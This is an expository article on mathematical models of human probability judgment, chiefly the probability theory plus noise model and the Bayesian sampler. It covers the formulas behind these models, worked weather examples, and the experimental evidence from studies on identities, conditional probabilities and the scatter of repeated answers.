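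The published means are also inconsistent with the algebra. Z1 minus Z4 should equal X, which averages −0.039, but the means of Z1 and Z4 differ by less than 0.01. A single figure seems to be the cause. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, a later paper by Costello, Watts and Fisher, breaks the results down by pair of events. It gives a mean Z1 of 0.56 for "windy" and "cold", where the other identities imply about 0.29. Using 0.29 would lower the overall mean of Z1 to about 0.22 and put Y at about zero.

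Costello and Watts pooled the values of X and Y, whose published means offset each other, and reported a combined average of almost exactly zero. The mean of X alone is −0.039, which is still close to zero. It would be more than three standard errors from zero if all 594 values of X were independent, but each student supplied nine of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Results for other events

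In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts compared results from several studies. The addition identity averaged 0.00 and −0.03 in two groups of students who judged different weather events, and −0.07 for future political and economic events. It averaged −0.03 in a study by Christopher Fisher and Christopher Wolfe, who asked about 34 descriptions of people's personalities. Identities with one surplus positive term averaged between 0.20 and 0.28 for the weather events and about 0.4 for the future political and economic events.

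Results for single pairs of events are a stricter test, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in a mean over many pairs. For the 16 pairs of weather and future events, the average value of the addition identity was within 0.08 of zero for all but one pair. The exception, at −0.19, was "Europe has grown noticeably poorer" and "unemployment in Europe is above 20%". Twelve of the 16 averages were negative. The identity therefore holds well compared with the other identities, where biases remain, but there may be a small downward bias that the basic model doesn't explain.

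### How high is the noise rate?

If the remaining bias equals d, people misread about a quarter of their memories of the weather. The rate would be higher for future events. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, 19 students judged five pairs of linked future events, such as a rise in cigarette tax and a later fall in smoking. The identities with one surplus term averaged from 0.22 to 0.48, depending on the events. With a noise rate of 0.4, people would on average give an impossible event a 40% chance and a certain one a 60% chance.

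Costello and colleagues thought that even 0.25 was unreasonably high. They pointed out that the values in the weather experiment were skewed, with a median of 0.2 and a most common value of about 0.1. They also noted that a rate of about 0.1 had worked best when they fitted the model to conjunction fallacies. But the derivation concerns the mean, which still needs explaining despite the lower median.

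The raw estimates also set an upper limit on the noise rate, because the formula gives an average estimate of d for an event that never occurs and a higher average for any other event. The 83 people in the first weather experiment gave "thundery" an average of 17%, so their noise rate can't have averaged more than 0.17. The figure of 0.25 came from different students, but the questions were very similar. Part of the bias in the identities therefore probably comes from something other than misreading at one fixed rate.

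### More noise for combined events

Later versions of the model keep the noise rate d for single events but use a slightly higher rate, d + Δd, for events joined by "and" or "or". Costello and colleagues reasoned that a quantity that depends on two uncertain quantities usually has a larger error than either of them.

The addition identity then no longer cancels exactly. Let S be P(A) + P(B), which also equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). The expected estimates for the two single events add up to (1 − 2d)S + 2d, and those for the two combined events to (1 − 2d − 2Δd)S + 2d + 2Δd. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves:

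Expected value of the addition identity = 2Δd(P(A) + P(B) − 1)

If Δd is 0.05 in the example, the man's average reports for "sunny and windy" and "sunny or windy" become 0.22 and 0.57. The identity then gives 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.22 − 0.57 = −0.03. This value would be zero if the two single probabilities added up to 1, and positive if they added up to more. An average close to zero over many pairs could therefore result from positive values for common events cancelling negative values for rare ones.

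The expected values of the other identities also become less uniform. For Z1 the value is now d + 2ΔdP(A), which is 0.13 in the example, and for Z3 it is d + 2Δd(1 − P(A)), which is 0.17.

The results for the 16 pairs of events don't settle whether the addition identity changes sign in this way. "Icy" and "snowy", which are both rare in Ireland, gave −0.05, as expected. "Cold" and "rainy", which are both common there, should have given a positive value but gave −0.07. About 30 people judged each weather pair, so the standard error is about 0.05 and neither result is strong evidence by itself.

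A second noise rate also allows "A and B" to have a higher average estimate than A or B, which a single rate rules out. This happened for 8 of the 12 pairs in the first weather experiment. For example, the average estimate was 24% for "sleety" and 37% for "cloudy and sleety". The model can't produce a gap larger than Δd, so this pair requires Δd to be at least 0.13, which is not a small increase.

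### Conditional probabilities

*A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) extends probability theory plus noise to conditional questions, such as how likely sun is on a windy day. In the model, a person answers by picking out the days they read as windy and counting how many of those they also read as sunny, and they can misread a day's wind or its sun.

On average he reads 42 of his 100 days as windy. To be counted as both windy and sunny, a day that was both needs two correct readings, which happens 81% of the time. A day that was only one of the two needs one correct reading and one error (9%), and a day that was neither needs two errors (1%). There are 10, 50 and 40 such days, so he counts 8.1 + 4.5 + 0.4 = 13 days as both. His expected estimate is 13/42, or about 31%, when the correct answer is 25%. The general formula is:

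Expected estimate of A given B = [(1 − 2d)²P(A and B) + d(1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(B) + d]

For the chance of wind on a sunny day, the expected estimate is 13/34, or about 38%, instead of 33%. Both estimates are too high, but together with his estimates for "sunny" and "windy" they satisfy Bayes' rule, which in this form requires that P(A given B)P(B) − P(B given A)P(A) = 0. Multiplying the expected estimate for sun on a windy day by the one for "windy" gives 0.13, and multiplying the expected estimate for wind on a sunny day by the one for "sunny" also gives 0.13. This result assumes that his estimates vary independently.

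His direct estimate for "sunny and windy" averages 0.18 rather than 0.13, because it depends on one mark per day instead of two. So P(A and B) − P(A given B)P(B), which should be zero, comes to 0.05. In the model, the value of this identity lies between d² and d(1 − d), depending on the events. Costello and Watts predicted that the average would be the midpoint, d/2.

Sixty-two students each answered 50 questions about the weather, and the answers of 60 were used to test 16 identities, including Bayes' rule. The model predicts a value of zero for eight of the identities, and their averages in the two groups were between −0.08 and 0.02. Bayes' rule averaged −0.01 in one group and 0.00 in the other. The four identities with a predicted value of d averaged 0.235, and the four with a predicted value of d/2 averaged 0.12.

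The ratio of two to one is stronger evidence than the doubling of Z5, because it compares separate answers and doesn't follow from algebra. It also held roughly for future events, where the averages were about 0.4 and 0.2. Conditional probabilities are also useful for comparing models. Zhu and colleagues showed that the Bayesian sampler and the noise model give the same average estimates for single and combined events, but different ones for conditional probabilities.

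### Inference from samples

In all these tasks, people estimate a proportion from cases they remember or imagine. *Probability Theory Plus Noise* also considers the reverse question of how likely a particular sample is for a given proportion. Costello and Watts assume that a person imagines many samples from a population with that proportion and counts how many match the sample in question, misreading items at the same rate d.

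Suppose the man imagines a place where 25% of days are sunny. With a noise rate of d = 0.1, he will read 0.8 × 25% + 10% = 30% of the imagined days as sunny. A weather record with 30% sunny days will then seem to him most typical of a place where the true figure is 25%, and he will match a record with 70% sunny days to a place where it is 75%. In general, he will match a sample with proportion p to a population with proportion (p − d)/(1 − 2d), as long as p is between d and 1 − d. Here the noise moves his estimates away from 50% instead of toward it.

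People can still give conservative answers when they infer which of two populations a sample came from. In a classic task, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% black, and another contains the reverse. An experimenter draws chips from one of the bags and asks how likely that bag is to be the mostly red one. People usually favour the right bag but with too little confidence.

In the noise model, a person with a noise rate of 0.1 will read as red 66% of the chips they imagine drawing from the mostly red bag, and 34% of those from the other bag. The bags seem more alike than they are, so the sample is less useful for telling them apart. After eight red chips and four black ones, the correct probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is about 97%. Costello and Watts derived an upper limit for the average estimate, which is about 93% in this case.

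The two effects of noise can cancel when a task involves both kinds of judgment. If the man misreads the weather record as well as the imagined days, he counts 34% of its days as sunny, and his estimate returns to (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8, or 30%. Costello and Watts used this to explain an experiment by the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues. Participants drew coloured circles one at a time from a hidden box and kept updating their estimate of the proportion of one colour. The computer occasionally replaced the box without telling them. Their median estimates followed the true proportion without systematic bias, and they typically noticed a change after about 12 draws.

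Costello and Watts simulated the task with 500 artificial participants per noise setting. Each participant saw 1,000 draws and remembered only the last 5 to 20. Adding noise only to the estimate of the proportion pulled the median estimates toward the middle, while adding it only to the inference pushed them outward. With a noise rate of 0.1 in both, the estimates were unbiased and participants typically noticed a change after 12 draws. This cancellation depends on the two rates being equal, which the model assumes. Without noise, the estimates were also unbiased and participants noticed changes after 10 draws, so the accuracy of Gallistel's participants is compatible with the noise model but isn't evidence of noise.

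## The Bayesian sampler

In the probability theory plus noise model, people's average estimates are biased because they misread some of what they remember. Zhu and colleagues showed that the same averages could arise without any misreading. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person counts a few cases correctly and then moves the estimate toward 50% because the sample is small.

Bayesian models assume that people combine evidence with prior expectations according to the rules of probability. These models describe perception, language and movement well, yet the probabilities people state break those rules. The Bayesian sampler is meant to explain this mismatch. Zhu and colleagues propose that the brain only draws samples and doesn't calculate with probabilities at all. An exact calculation would take far too long for most real events, and statisticians with the same problem have their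 computers draw random samples instead.

In choice experiments where one of two responses is correct 70% of the time, the best strategy is to choose that response every time, but many people choose it on about 70% of trials. Sampling could explain this, because someone who recalls a single case before each choice and follows it would also choose that response about 70% of the time. People come closer to the best strategy when the rewards are larger, perhaps because they then recall more cases.

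### Correcting the count

Raw frequencies from small samples are often extreme. A single successful throw at the coconut shy gives a success rate of 100%. Someone who relied on raw frequencies would conclude that their lottery numbers will never come up because they never have.

In the Bayesian sampler, people avoid such conclusions by starting from a prior, an assumption about how common different probabilities are. The prior is a symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(β, β), which gives each probability p a weight proportional to p^(β−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). If β is 1, all probabilities are equally likely in advance. A higher β favours probabilities near one half, and a lower β favours those near 0 and 1.

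Suppose a person draws N cases and the event occurs in S of them. For a given p, the chance of this result is proportional to p^S × (1 − p)^(N−S). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance, which gives:

p^(S+β−1) × (1 − p)^(N−S+β−1)

This is another Beta distribution, Beta(S + β, N − S + β). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), and Zhu and colleagues assume that people report the mean:

Estimate of A = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

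In effect, the person adds 2β imaginary cases to the sample, half of them successes. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The imaginary cases change the estimate less as the real sample grows.

Statisticians disagree about which β best represents ignorance. Thomas Bayes suggested 1, Harold Jeffreys suggested 0.5, and J. B. S. Haldane suggested a value approaching 0, which leaves the raw frequency unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from language, using how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in a large collection of British texts and the numbers people assign to those phrases. A β of 0.27 fitted best.

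### The same averages without misreading

Suppose the man with 100 remembered days draws eight of them at random for each question, reads them all correctly and has a β of 1, so that he answers (S + 1)/10. Since 30% of his days were sunny, an average of 2.4 of the eight will be sunny, and his average estimate will be 3.4/10, or 34%. His averages for "windy", "sunny and windy" and "sunny or windy" will be 42%, 18% and 58%. The noise model gave the same four numbers when he misread one mark in ten.

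In general, S averages N × P(A), so:

Expected estimate of A = [N / (N + 2β)] P(A) + β / (N + 2β)

If d = β/(N + 2β), then 1 − 2d = N/(N + 2β), and the formula becomes (1 − 2d)P(A) + d, as in the noise model. The two models therefore give the same average for every identity made up of single and combined events. The noise model assumes a higher error rate for combined events, and the Bayesian sampler can match this by assuming that people draw fewer cases for them. Costello and Watts's results for the addition identity and related identities support both models equally.

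Given the equivalence, the high noise rates in those results have another possible interpretation. With β = 1, a bias of 0.25 in the weather identities means that people draw only two cases for each judgment, rather than that they misread a quarter of their memories. The bias of about 0.4 for future events is harder to explain, because d can't exceed 1/3 when β is 1 or less, even if people draw a single case. The average estimate of 17% for "thundery" remains just as much of a problem, because d is still the average estimate for an event that never occurs.

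### What the correction gains and costs

The correction reduces the error of an estimate when samples are small. The squared error of a raw frequency averages P(1 − P)/N. If all latent probabilities are equally common, this comes to 1/(6N), while the corrected estimate with β = 1 has an average squared error of 1/(6(N + 2)), so the correction reduces the error exactly as much as two extra cases would. The table shows the square roots of these averages as typical errors, along with the bias d that the correction introduces.

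| Cases drawn | Typical error, raw frequency | Typical error, corrected | Bias d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 points | 24 points | 0.33 |
| 2 | 29 points | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 8 | 14 points | 13 points | 0.10 |
| 18 | 10 points | 9 points | 0.05 |

Zhu and colleagues used simulations to test whether the gain survives when the prior is wrong. Their sampler always used a β of 1, while the latent probabilities came from distributions ranging from very extreme to tightly clustered around one half. When the sampler drew one to four cases, the correction helped as long as the prior was close to the true distribution, but it made little difference with ten.

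Whether the correction improves accuracy depends on which probabilities people meet. With eight cases and β = 1, it reduces the average error for latent probabilities between about 14% and 86% but increases it for more extreme ones. If the probabilities people meet follow the distribution estimated from language, more than half are below 10% or above 90%. A person with a β of 1 would then be less accurate than someone who reported raw frequencies, even with as few as two cases. A β of 0.27 would improve accuracy for any sample size, but only by as much as adding half a case to the sample would.

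Correcting the frequencies can make the estimates incoherent. From the single successful throw, the visitor would estimate a 2/3 chance of hitting the coconut, a 2/3 chance of hitting it and knocking it off, and a 1/3 chance of hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. The raw frequencies of 1, 1 and 0 are coherent. Zhu and colleagues think this matters little, because someone who draws new cases for every question will give incoherent answers anyway. However, raw frequencies are still coherent on average, unlike corrected ones.

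A different prior would avoid this problem. The man could divide his two imaginary days equally among the four kinds of day: sunny and windy, only sunny, only windy, and neither. He would add one day to his count for "sunny", half a day to his count for "sunny and windy" and one and a half days to his count for "sunny or windy". His averages would be 34% for "sunny", 42% for "windy", 13% for both and 63% for at least one, and they would satisfy every identity. People's averages don't satisfy every identity, so people don't seem to use such a prior.

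Zhu and colleagues suggest that people apply the same correction to single and combined events because real events don't come labelled as one or the other. Success at the coconut shy, for example, might mean knocking the coconut off, or knocking it off without breaking it. But they acknowledge that using the same correction requires inconsistent assumptions. With β = 1, before the man recalls anything, he expects a probability of 50% for "sunny and windy" and also 50% for "sunny and not windy". He should therefore expect 100% for "sunny", but he expects 50%.

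The Bayesian sampler treats conservatism as a reasonable precaution rather than a mistake. Someone who recalls eight days without thunder has no grounds for ruling thunder out, so an estimate above zero is sensible even if the latent probability is zero. This is rational only given a rough, all-purpose prior. Misreading recalled events has the same effect on average estimates, and Zhu and colleagues speculate that natural selection may have left such noise in the brain because it makes estimates more accurate.

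### Conditional probabilities

The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of sun on a windy day. In the noise model, the man picks out the windy days from all those he remembers. In the Bayesian sampler, he draws only windy days and corrects the count as usual. Zhu and colleagues consider this more efficient. For example, a visitor judging her own next throw at a coconut would have to discard nearly all her samples if she imagined throws by anyone, at coconuts of any size.

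The sampler's expected estimate of A given B is (1 − 2d)P(A given B) + d. For sun on a windy day, with a latent probability of 25%, this gives 30%. The noise model gives 31%, a difference too small to test.

The two models' estimates differ much more for rare events that usually occur together. Suppose 10 of the man's 100 days were frosty, 10 were icy and eight were both, so that 80% of the frosty days were icy. The sampler's average estimate of that share is 74%. In the noise model with d = 0.1, he recognises nine of the ten frosty days but also misreads nine of the other 90 as frosty. Half the days he takes to be frosty were not frosty, and few of those were icy, so his average estimate is 43%.

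The rule P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) − P(A) = 0 provides a test that doesn't require knowing the latent probabilities. In the noise model it holds on average, because the days he reads as icy divide into those he reads as frosty and those he doesn't. In the sampler, the expected value is:

d(1 − 2d)[P(A given B) + P(A given not B) − 2P(A)]

For the icy and frosty days this is 0.08 × (0.80 + 0.02 − 0.20), or about 0.05. For two common events that are just as closely linked, it is about −0.05. It is zero for independent events, so earlier experiments could easily have missed the difference, since Costello and Watts hadn't chosen their weather pairs to test for it.

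### The two experiments

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people from a student panel at the University of Warwick about the weather in England on a random day. The questions covered two pairs of closely linked events, the rare "icy" and "frosty" and the common "normal" and "typical". Participants answered each of 40 questions three times, using whole numbers from 0 to 100.

The researchers calculated the identity above and three similar ones for each pair. The noise model predicts that all eight averages will be zero. Seven differed significantly from zero in the direction the sampler predicts, with positive values for "icy" and "frosty" and negative ones for "normal" and "typical".

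They also fitted the models to each person's average answers. They estimated three latent probabilities for each pair of events along with the model's parameters, because the latent probabilities can't be observed. After a penalty for the number of parameters, the Bayesian sampler fitted best for 40 people, the noise model for 18 and raw frequencies for one.

Because the two words are near-synonyms, people may take "normal or typical" to be one description followed by a paraphrase. This can't explain the seven deviations, because none of the four identities includes an "or" question. The sampler was also still the best model for 63% of people when Zhu and colleagues left out the "or" questions. Some participants may also have reasoned that the two words mean the same thing and answered 0 or 100 without sampling. Excluding the 19 people who ever gave such an answer left six of the eight deviations.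 The sampler was then the best model for 60% of the remaining 40 people, which is not significantly more than half.

In the other experiment, 84 people answered similar questions about "cold" and "rainy" and about "windy" and "cloudy". These events are only mildly related, so both models predict values close to zero for the four identities. Seven of the eight averages did not differ significantly from zero. The sampler was the best model for 52 people and the noise model for the other 32.

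These results mainly concern how people handle the condition in a conditional question. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the man drew only frosty days and then misread some of their ice marks, the noise model would predict the same averages as the sampler for every question in the experiments. Average answers therefore can't show whether the bias comes from misreading or from a prior.

### The spread of single answers

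Single answers can help to distinguish misreading from correction, because misreading happens before the count and correction happens after it. With eight cases and a β of 1, the man can never answer less than 10% or more than 90%. In general, the sampler's lowest possible answer is d and its highest is 1 − d. If he instead misreads one mark in ten and reports the raw count, his average answer is the same, but he will answer 0% for "sunny and windy" about one time in five.

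Zhu and colleagues compared each person's single answers with the distributions that the models predict. They measured the mismatch by how far the predicted answers would have to shift to match the actual ones. Which model fitted better depended on the largest sample size they allowed. With a limit of 17 cases, the sampler fitted significantly more people than the noise model did in both experiments. With much higher limits, neither model had a significant advantage for the closely linked events. For the mildly related events, the noise model did better once the limit reached 24.

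Large samples help the noise model because it has separate parameters for bias and scatter. A person who reads 200 marks and misreads a quarter of them will give steady answers that are still far from the latent probability. In the sampler, a sample of 200 removes almost all of the bias along with the scatter, if β is no higher than 1. But rounding may make people's answers look steadier than their underlying estimates, so the noise model's advantage could be an artefact. The comparison also did not allow for differences in the models' flexibility.

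### Powell's comparison

Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalysed the data from both experiments with methods that address some of these problems. He estimated all participants' parameters together, so that each person's data helped to estimate the others' parameters, and judged the models by how well they were expected to predict new answers.

For average answers, the sampler's treatment of conditional questions was clearly better than the original noise model's. Powell illustrates the difference with the chance of rain in London tomorrow. In the original noise model, a person uses a special two-step count to judge this chance given that it rained today, but not when they first learn that it rained today and then judge the chance of rain tomorrow. The results suggest that in both cases people first take the condition into account and then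 draw cases.

The best model for the averages also had no upper limit on β. A β of 1 allows a bias d of at most 1/3, but the estimated d was higher than that for 11 people in the experiment with closely linked events and 37 in the other. This version of the sampler gives mathematically the same averages as a noise model in which people draw only cases that meet the condition.

Individual answers fitted the noise model better than the sampler. Powell found that 41% of answers in one experiment and 60% in the other were outside the range from d to 1 − d for the person who gave them. Rounding could explain some of these, since someone who means 14% may say 10%. He therefore added rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% to both models, along with a share of stray answers that the model leaves unexplained. Under the noise model, 11% of answers were stray for the closely linked events and 4% for the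 others. Under the sampler, 43% and 26% were stray, and the fit was still much worse.

According to the Bayesian sampler, people who draw fewer cases should give answers that are more scattered and closer to 50%. Powell didn't find this pattern across participants. Some seemed to draw about 20 cases but still had a d of about 0.3, which would require a β of about 15. They would in effect be adding 30 imaginary cases to 20 real ones, and it is hard to see why that would be a sensible precaution.

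Powell concludes that people misread cases, as Costello and Watts proposed, but condition on information as in the Bayesian sampler. He acknowledges that his preference for noise depends on his assumptions about rounding and stray answers, and that other assumptions might give different results. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, favour the sampler because of how the variance of repeated answers changes with their mean.

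### When coherence and accuracy rise together

The Bayesian sampler makes estimates more accurate but less coherent. Mathematically, one would expect accuracy and coherence to go together, because for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. The squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, but would add up to 0.50 if both estimates were 50%.

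Earlier studies had found little link between the coherence of people's probability judgments and their accuracy. More experienced doctors gave more accurate estimates but not more coherent ones, and coherence and accuracy were almost uncorrelated among professional economists. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) looked for the link in poker, where the correct probabilities are known. The participants were 45 people who had never played, 37 occasional players and 186 experts recruited from an online forum for professionals.

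Participants had up to a minute to estimate how many of 1,000 random three-card deals would fit a description. The descriptions came in sets of three that covered every possibility, such as cards from one, two or three suits, so the estimates in each set should have added up to 1,000. A second task had the same probabilities but used coloured balls in an urn. The researchers always compared a person's coherence on one set with their accuracy on another, because random errors in the same answers would have made both look worse and created a false link between them.

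This gave 30 correlations for each group, of which 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts. None was significantly negative. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups. Differences in recent poker experience or knowledge of gambling fallacies explained almost none of the correlation within each group.

The Bayesian sampler can accommodate both the trade-off and the positive link. For a fixed number of cases, a suitable β makes a person's estimates more accurate and less coherent on average. But people may differ in how many cases they draw, and larger samples improve both accuracy and coherence. In the table above, going from two cases to 18 reduces the typical corrected error from 20 points to 9 and the bias d from 0.25 to 0.05. Zhu and colleagues reproduced the correlations by simulating people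 who draw different numbers of cases. In their model, the strength of the link also depends on the probabilities in question, and in some of the earlier studies the link would have been too weak to detect.

The poker results don't favour the sampler over the noise model, because people who misread fewer cases would also be more coherent and more accurate. The results also don't directly show that the better participants drew more cases, since greater care or better arithmetic could have had the same effect.

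## What the scatter of repeated judgments shows

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler can predict the same average for a person's repeated answers to a question, but when they do, they predict different amounts of scatter. How the scatter changes with the average is also evidence about whether people sample at all.

### Three predictions about variance

Variance measures scatter as the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the answers.

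Suppose the man with 100 remembered days doesn't sample. He arrives at the same value every time but reports it with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of his reports is then the same for rare and common events, except close to 0% and 100%, where the scale cuts off some of the errors.

If he samples, the variance depends on the mean. A draw that counts as sunny with probability q adds 1 or 0 to his total and has a variance of q(1 − q). The proportion of sunny days in N independent draws has a variance of q(1 − q)/N. In the noise model, q is the chance that he reads a day as sunny, rightly or wrongly, and this equals his expected report E. Therefore:

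Variance in the noise model = E(1 − E)/N

The noise rate d doesn't appear in this formula because misreading changes the mean and the variance together, which keeps the answers on the same curve. The formula holds only if he draws days at random. If he read all 100 days each time, with d = 0.1, only his misreadings would vary, and the standard deviation would be 3 points for every event.

In the Bayesian sampler, he counts S cases correctly and reports (S + β)/(N + 2β). This equals (1 − 2d)S/N + d, where d is now β/(N + 2β). Adding d doesn't affect the variance, but multiplying by 1 − 2d reduces it to (1 − 2d)²P(A)(1 − P(A))/N. Replacing P(A) with (E − d)/(1 − 2d) gives:

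Variance in the Bayesian sampler = [E(1 − E) − d(1 − d)]/N = E(1 − E)/N − β(N + β)/(N(N + 2β)²)

This is the noise model's curve lowered by a constant. The table shows the standard deviations for eight draws, with a noise rate of 0.1 in the noise model and a β of 1 in the sampler.

| Event | Mean report | Fixed error | Noise model | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that never occurs | 10% | 10 points | 11 points | 0 points |
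| Sunny and windy | 18% | 10 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| Sunny | 34% | 10 points | 17 points | 13 points |
| One that occurs half the time | 50% | 10 points | 18 points | 14 points |

The models differ most for the event that never occurs. In the noise model, he sometimes misreads a day or two as examples of it, so his answers vary. In the sampling model, he always counts zero cases out of eight and answers 10%.

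Both sampling models predict that variance plotted against the mean forms an inverted U, with the most scatter in the middle of the scale. This pattern is called the mean-variance signature. The noise model's curve reaches zero at 0% and 100%, and the sampler's at d and 1 − d. We can therefore calculate the sampler's d from the width of its curve, and then the sample size N from the height. If the curve runs from 10% to 90% and peaks at a variance of 0.02, d is 0.1, N is 0.8²/(4 × 0.02) = 8, and β is dN/(1 − 2d) = 1.

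Plotting the variance against E(1 − E) turns the curve into a straight line. The slope is 1/N in both models, and the intercept is zero in the noise model and −d(1 − d)/N in the sampler. Researchers can fit this line without knowing the latent probabilities.

### Fitting the curve

Sundh and colleagues fitted such lines to four experiments in which people answered every question three times. They reused the two weather experiments that Zhu and colleagues had run to test the Bayesian sampler, and added a third weather experiment and one about future events, such as an early British election and a second term for President Biden. Most participants were students at the University of Warwick.

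| Events | People | Slope | Intercept | N | β | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy and frosty; normal and typical | 59 | 0.372 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Cold and rainy; windy and cloudy; warm and snowy | 84 | 0.150 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Snowy and stormy; thundery and humid; mild and foggy | 69 | 0.324 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Future events | 111 | 0.156 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

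The slopes are strong evidence against a fixed error. When Sundh and colleagues simulated a model that adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the slopes were at most 0.043, even when they cut the answers off at 0% and 100%. The intercepts were positive.

All four intercepts in the experiments were significantly negative, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. Three answers give only a rough estimate of a variance, so the researchers checked the method on simulated groups of 80 people. The method found a significant intercept in all 100 groups that adjusted their counts and in none of the 100 that didn't. It is much less reliable for individuals. Only 76 of the 323 real participants had a significantly negative intercept. In the simulations, the method detected the adjustment in half of the people who drew three cases with a β of 0.33, and in 11% of those who drew five.

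The estimated samples are small. For the two older experiments, Zhu and colleagues had estimated median sample sizes of 10 and 48 by comparing whole distributions of answers. In simulations, that method overestimated the sample size by about 20 on average, while fitting a straight line overestimated it by 0.8. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will still seem to have drawn large samples.

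The estimates of β are close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues derived from the use of probability phrases in English. People with smaller estimated samples also had a higher d, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.54. People would show this pattern if they adjusted more when they had less evidence, though Powell had not found it. But N and d come from the same fitted line, and an error that makes the line too steep also tends to make its intercept too low. Such an error would produce a small N and a large d in someone who made no adjustment.

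### Other sources of a negative intercept

Typing mistakes and misunderstood questions add variance, so they would normally hide a negative intercept rather than create one. Rounding could create a small one, because someone whose estimates range from 3% to 7% may answer 5% every time. Error with a fixed spread, cut off at the ends of the scale, could create a negative intercept only if its standard deviation were above about 30 points, and the median standard deviation in these experiments was 10 points or less.

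Random error on the log-odds scale is a more serious alternative, because it changes probabilities near 0% and 100% less than those in the middle and so produces an inverted U even if no cases are counted. According to Sundh and colleagues, an error with a standard deviation of about 0.8 on that scale could match the negative intercepts they observed. They still prefer the sampler because it predicts a negative intercept for all values of N and β, while the log-odds account does so only with particular settings.

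The adjustment is also too small to explain most of the bias in people's average answers. The scatter implies a typical d of at most 0.08, whereas Costello and Watts's weather identities give about 0.25 and Powell's fit to the second experiment gives more than 1/3 for many people.

People might both misread cases and adjust the count. Misreading doesn't move answers off the curve, so the curve would show only the adjustment. If the total bias is 0.25 and the adjustment contributes 0.08, people would have to misread about a fifth of the cases. Sundh and colleagues accept that both processes may occur, but they thought misreading could add little because earlier work had usually assumed a total bias of about 0.1. They also find it odd that people would misread cases they had only imagined. Someone who corrects for small samples should arguably correct for misreading too.

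### Judging visible proportions

Experimenters can control what people see on a screen, whereas nobody knows the probabilities in a participant's memory of the weather. Howe and Costello (2017), in *Probability judgement from samples*, showed people 460 images of coloured shapes, some solid and some hollow, for two seconds each. After each image, participants used a slider to estimate the chance that a random shape from it would be, for example, red, or red and solid. They judged each proportion 20 times, with the shapes in new positions each time. Nine people took part, and the analysis included seven.

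Estimates for single attributes differed from the true proportion by 4 points on average, and estimates for combinations by 10 points. The standard deviation roughly followed an inverted U: it was 5 points for an attribute with a true proportion of 10%, about 8 points for 50% and 70%, and 7 points for 90%. Random samples of about 30 would produce this much scatter. That sample size is far larger than the one for the weather, perhaps because people could see the shapes and didn't have to recall them.

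One combination made up only 2% of the shapes, but the average estimate was 14%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Estimates from someone who sampled 30 shapes and read them all correctly would have a standard deviation below 3 points, and adjusting the count would reduce it further. If that person misread enough shapes to raise the average to 14%, the standard deviation would rise to about 6 points. The result therefore suggests misreading, although careless use of the slider could also add scatter.

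People whose answers varied more tended to commit more conjunction and disjunction fallacies. The four correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.89, but with a sample of seven people, only the highest is statistically significant. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020), a doctoral thesis at University College Dublin, describes four experiments in which the scatter of answers also reliably predicted both fallacies and was large enough to account for them. The scatter followed the binomial distribution, the pattern that independent random draws produce.

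In a 2020 article, Howe and Costello related the variance of answers to the true probability instead of to the average answer. In the noise model, misreading changes this curve because it makes answers vary even when the true probability is zero. Sundh and colleagues consider the average answer a better basis for detecting a prior, since misreading can't affect the result.

### Samples that resemble each other

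All these formulas assume independent draws, but what comes to mind often depends on what came to mind just before. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) models this dependence. Independent sampling would require access to the whole range of possibilities at once. The model instead uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that start from one possibility and move step by step to others, visiting probable ones more often. Most steps are short, so successive samples resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation.

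Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and a woman has to say whether there were more than 25. She samples possible numbers one at a time, perhaps 23, 24, 24 and 26. Each sample counts for or against "more than 25", and she stops when one side leads by a set margin. Her confidence is the proportion of samples on the winning side, adjusted by a prior as in the Bayesian sampler. Each sample takes time, so her response time depends on how many she needs. If she has to estimate the number of dots, she gives her latest sample. If she has to state a probability, she draws a fixed number of samples and adjusts the count.

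With a margin of two and a β of 1, a person whose first two samples agree stops with a confidence of 3/4, or 75%. If she needs 100 samples, the final count is 51 to 49 and her confidence is 52/102, or about 51%. So the model predicts that people will be more confident in decisions they reach quickly, and experiments confirm this. Experiments also show that people are slower and more confident when an experimenter asks for accuracy instead of speed. The model reproduces this if the request for accuracy makes people require a larger margin.

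Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the model in simulations to see which findings depended on each. In difficult tasks that emphasise accuracy, people's wrong decisions take longer on average than their right ones. The simulations reproduced this only when successive samples were correlated and the decision-maker could choose when to stop sampling. Wrong decisions are faster than right ones in easy tasks that emphasise speed, and the model reproduces this only if its prior shifts toward whichever answer was correct on the previous trial.

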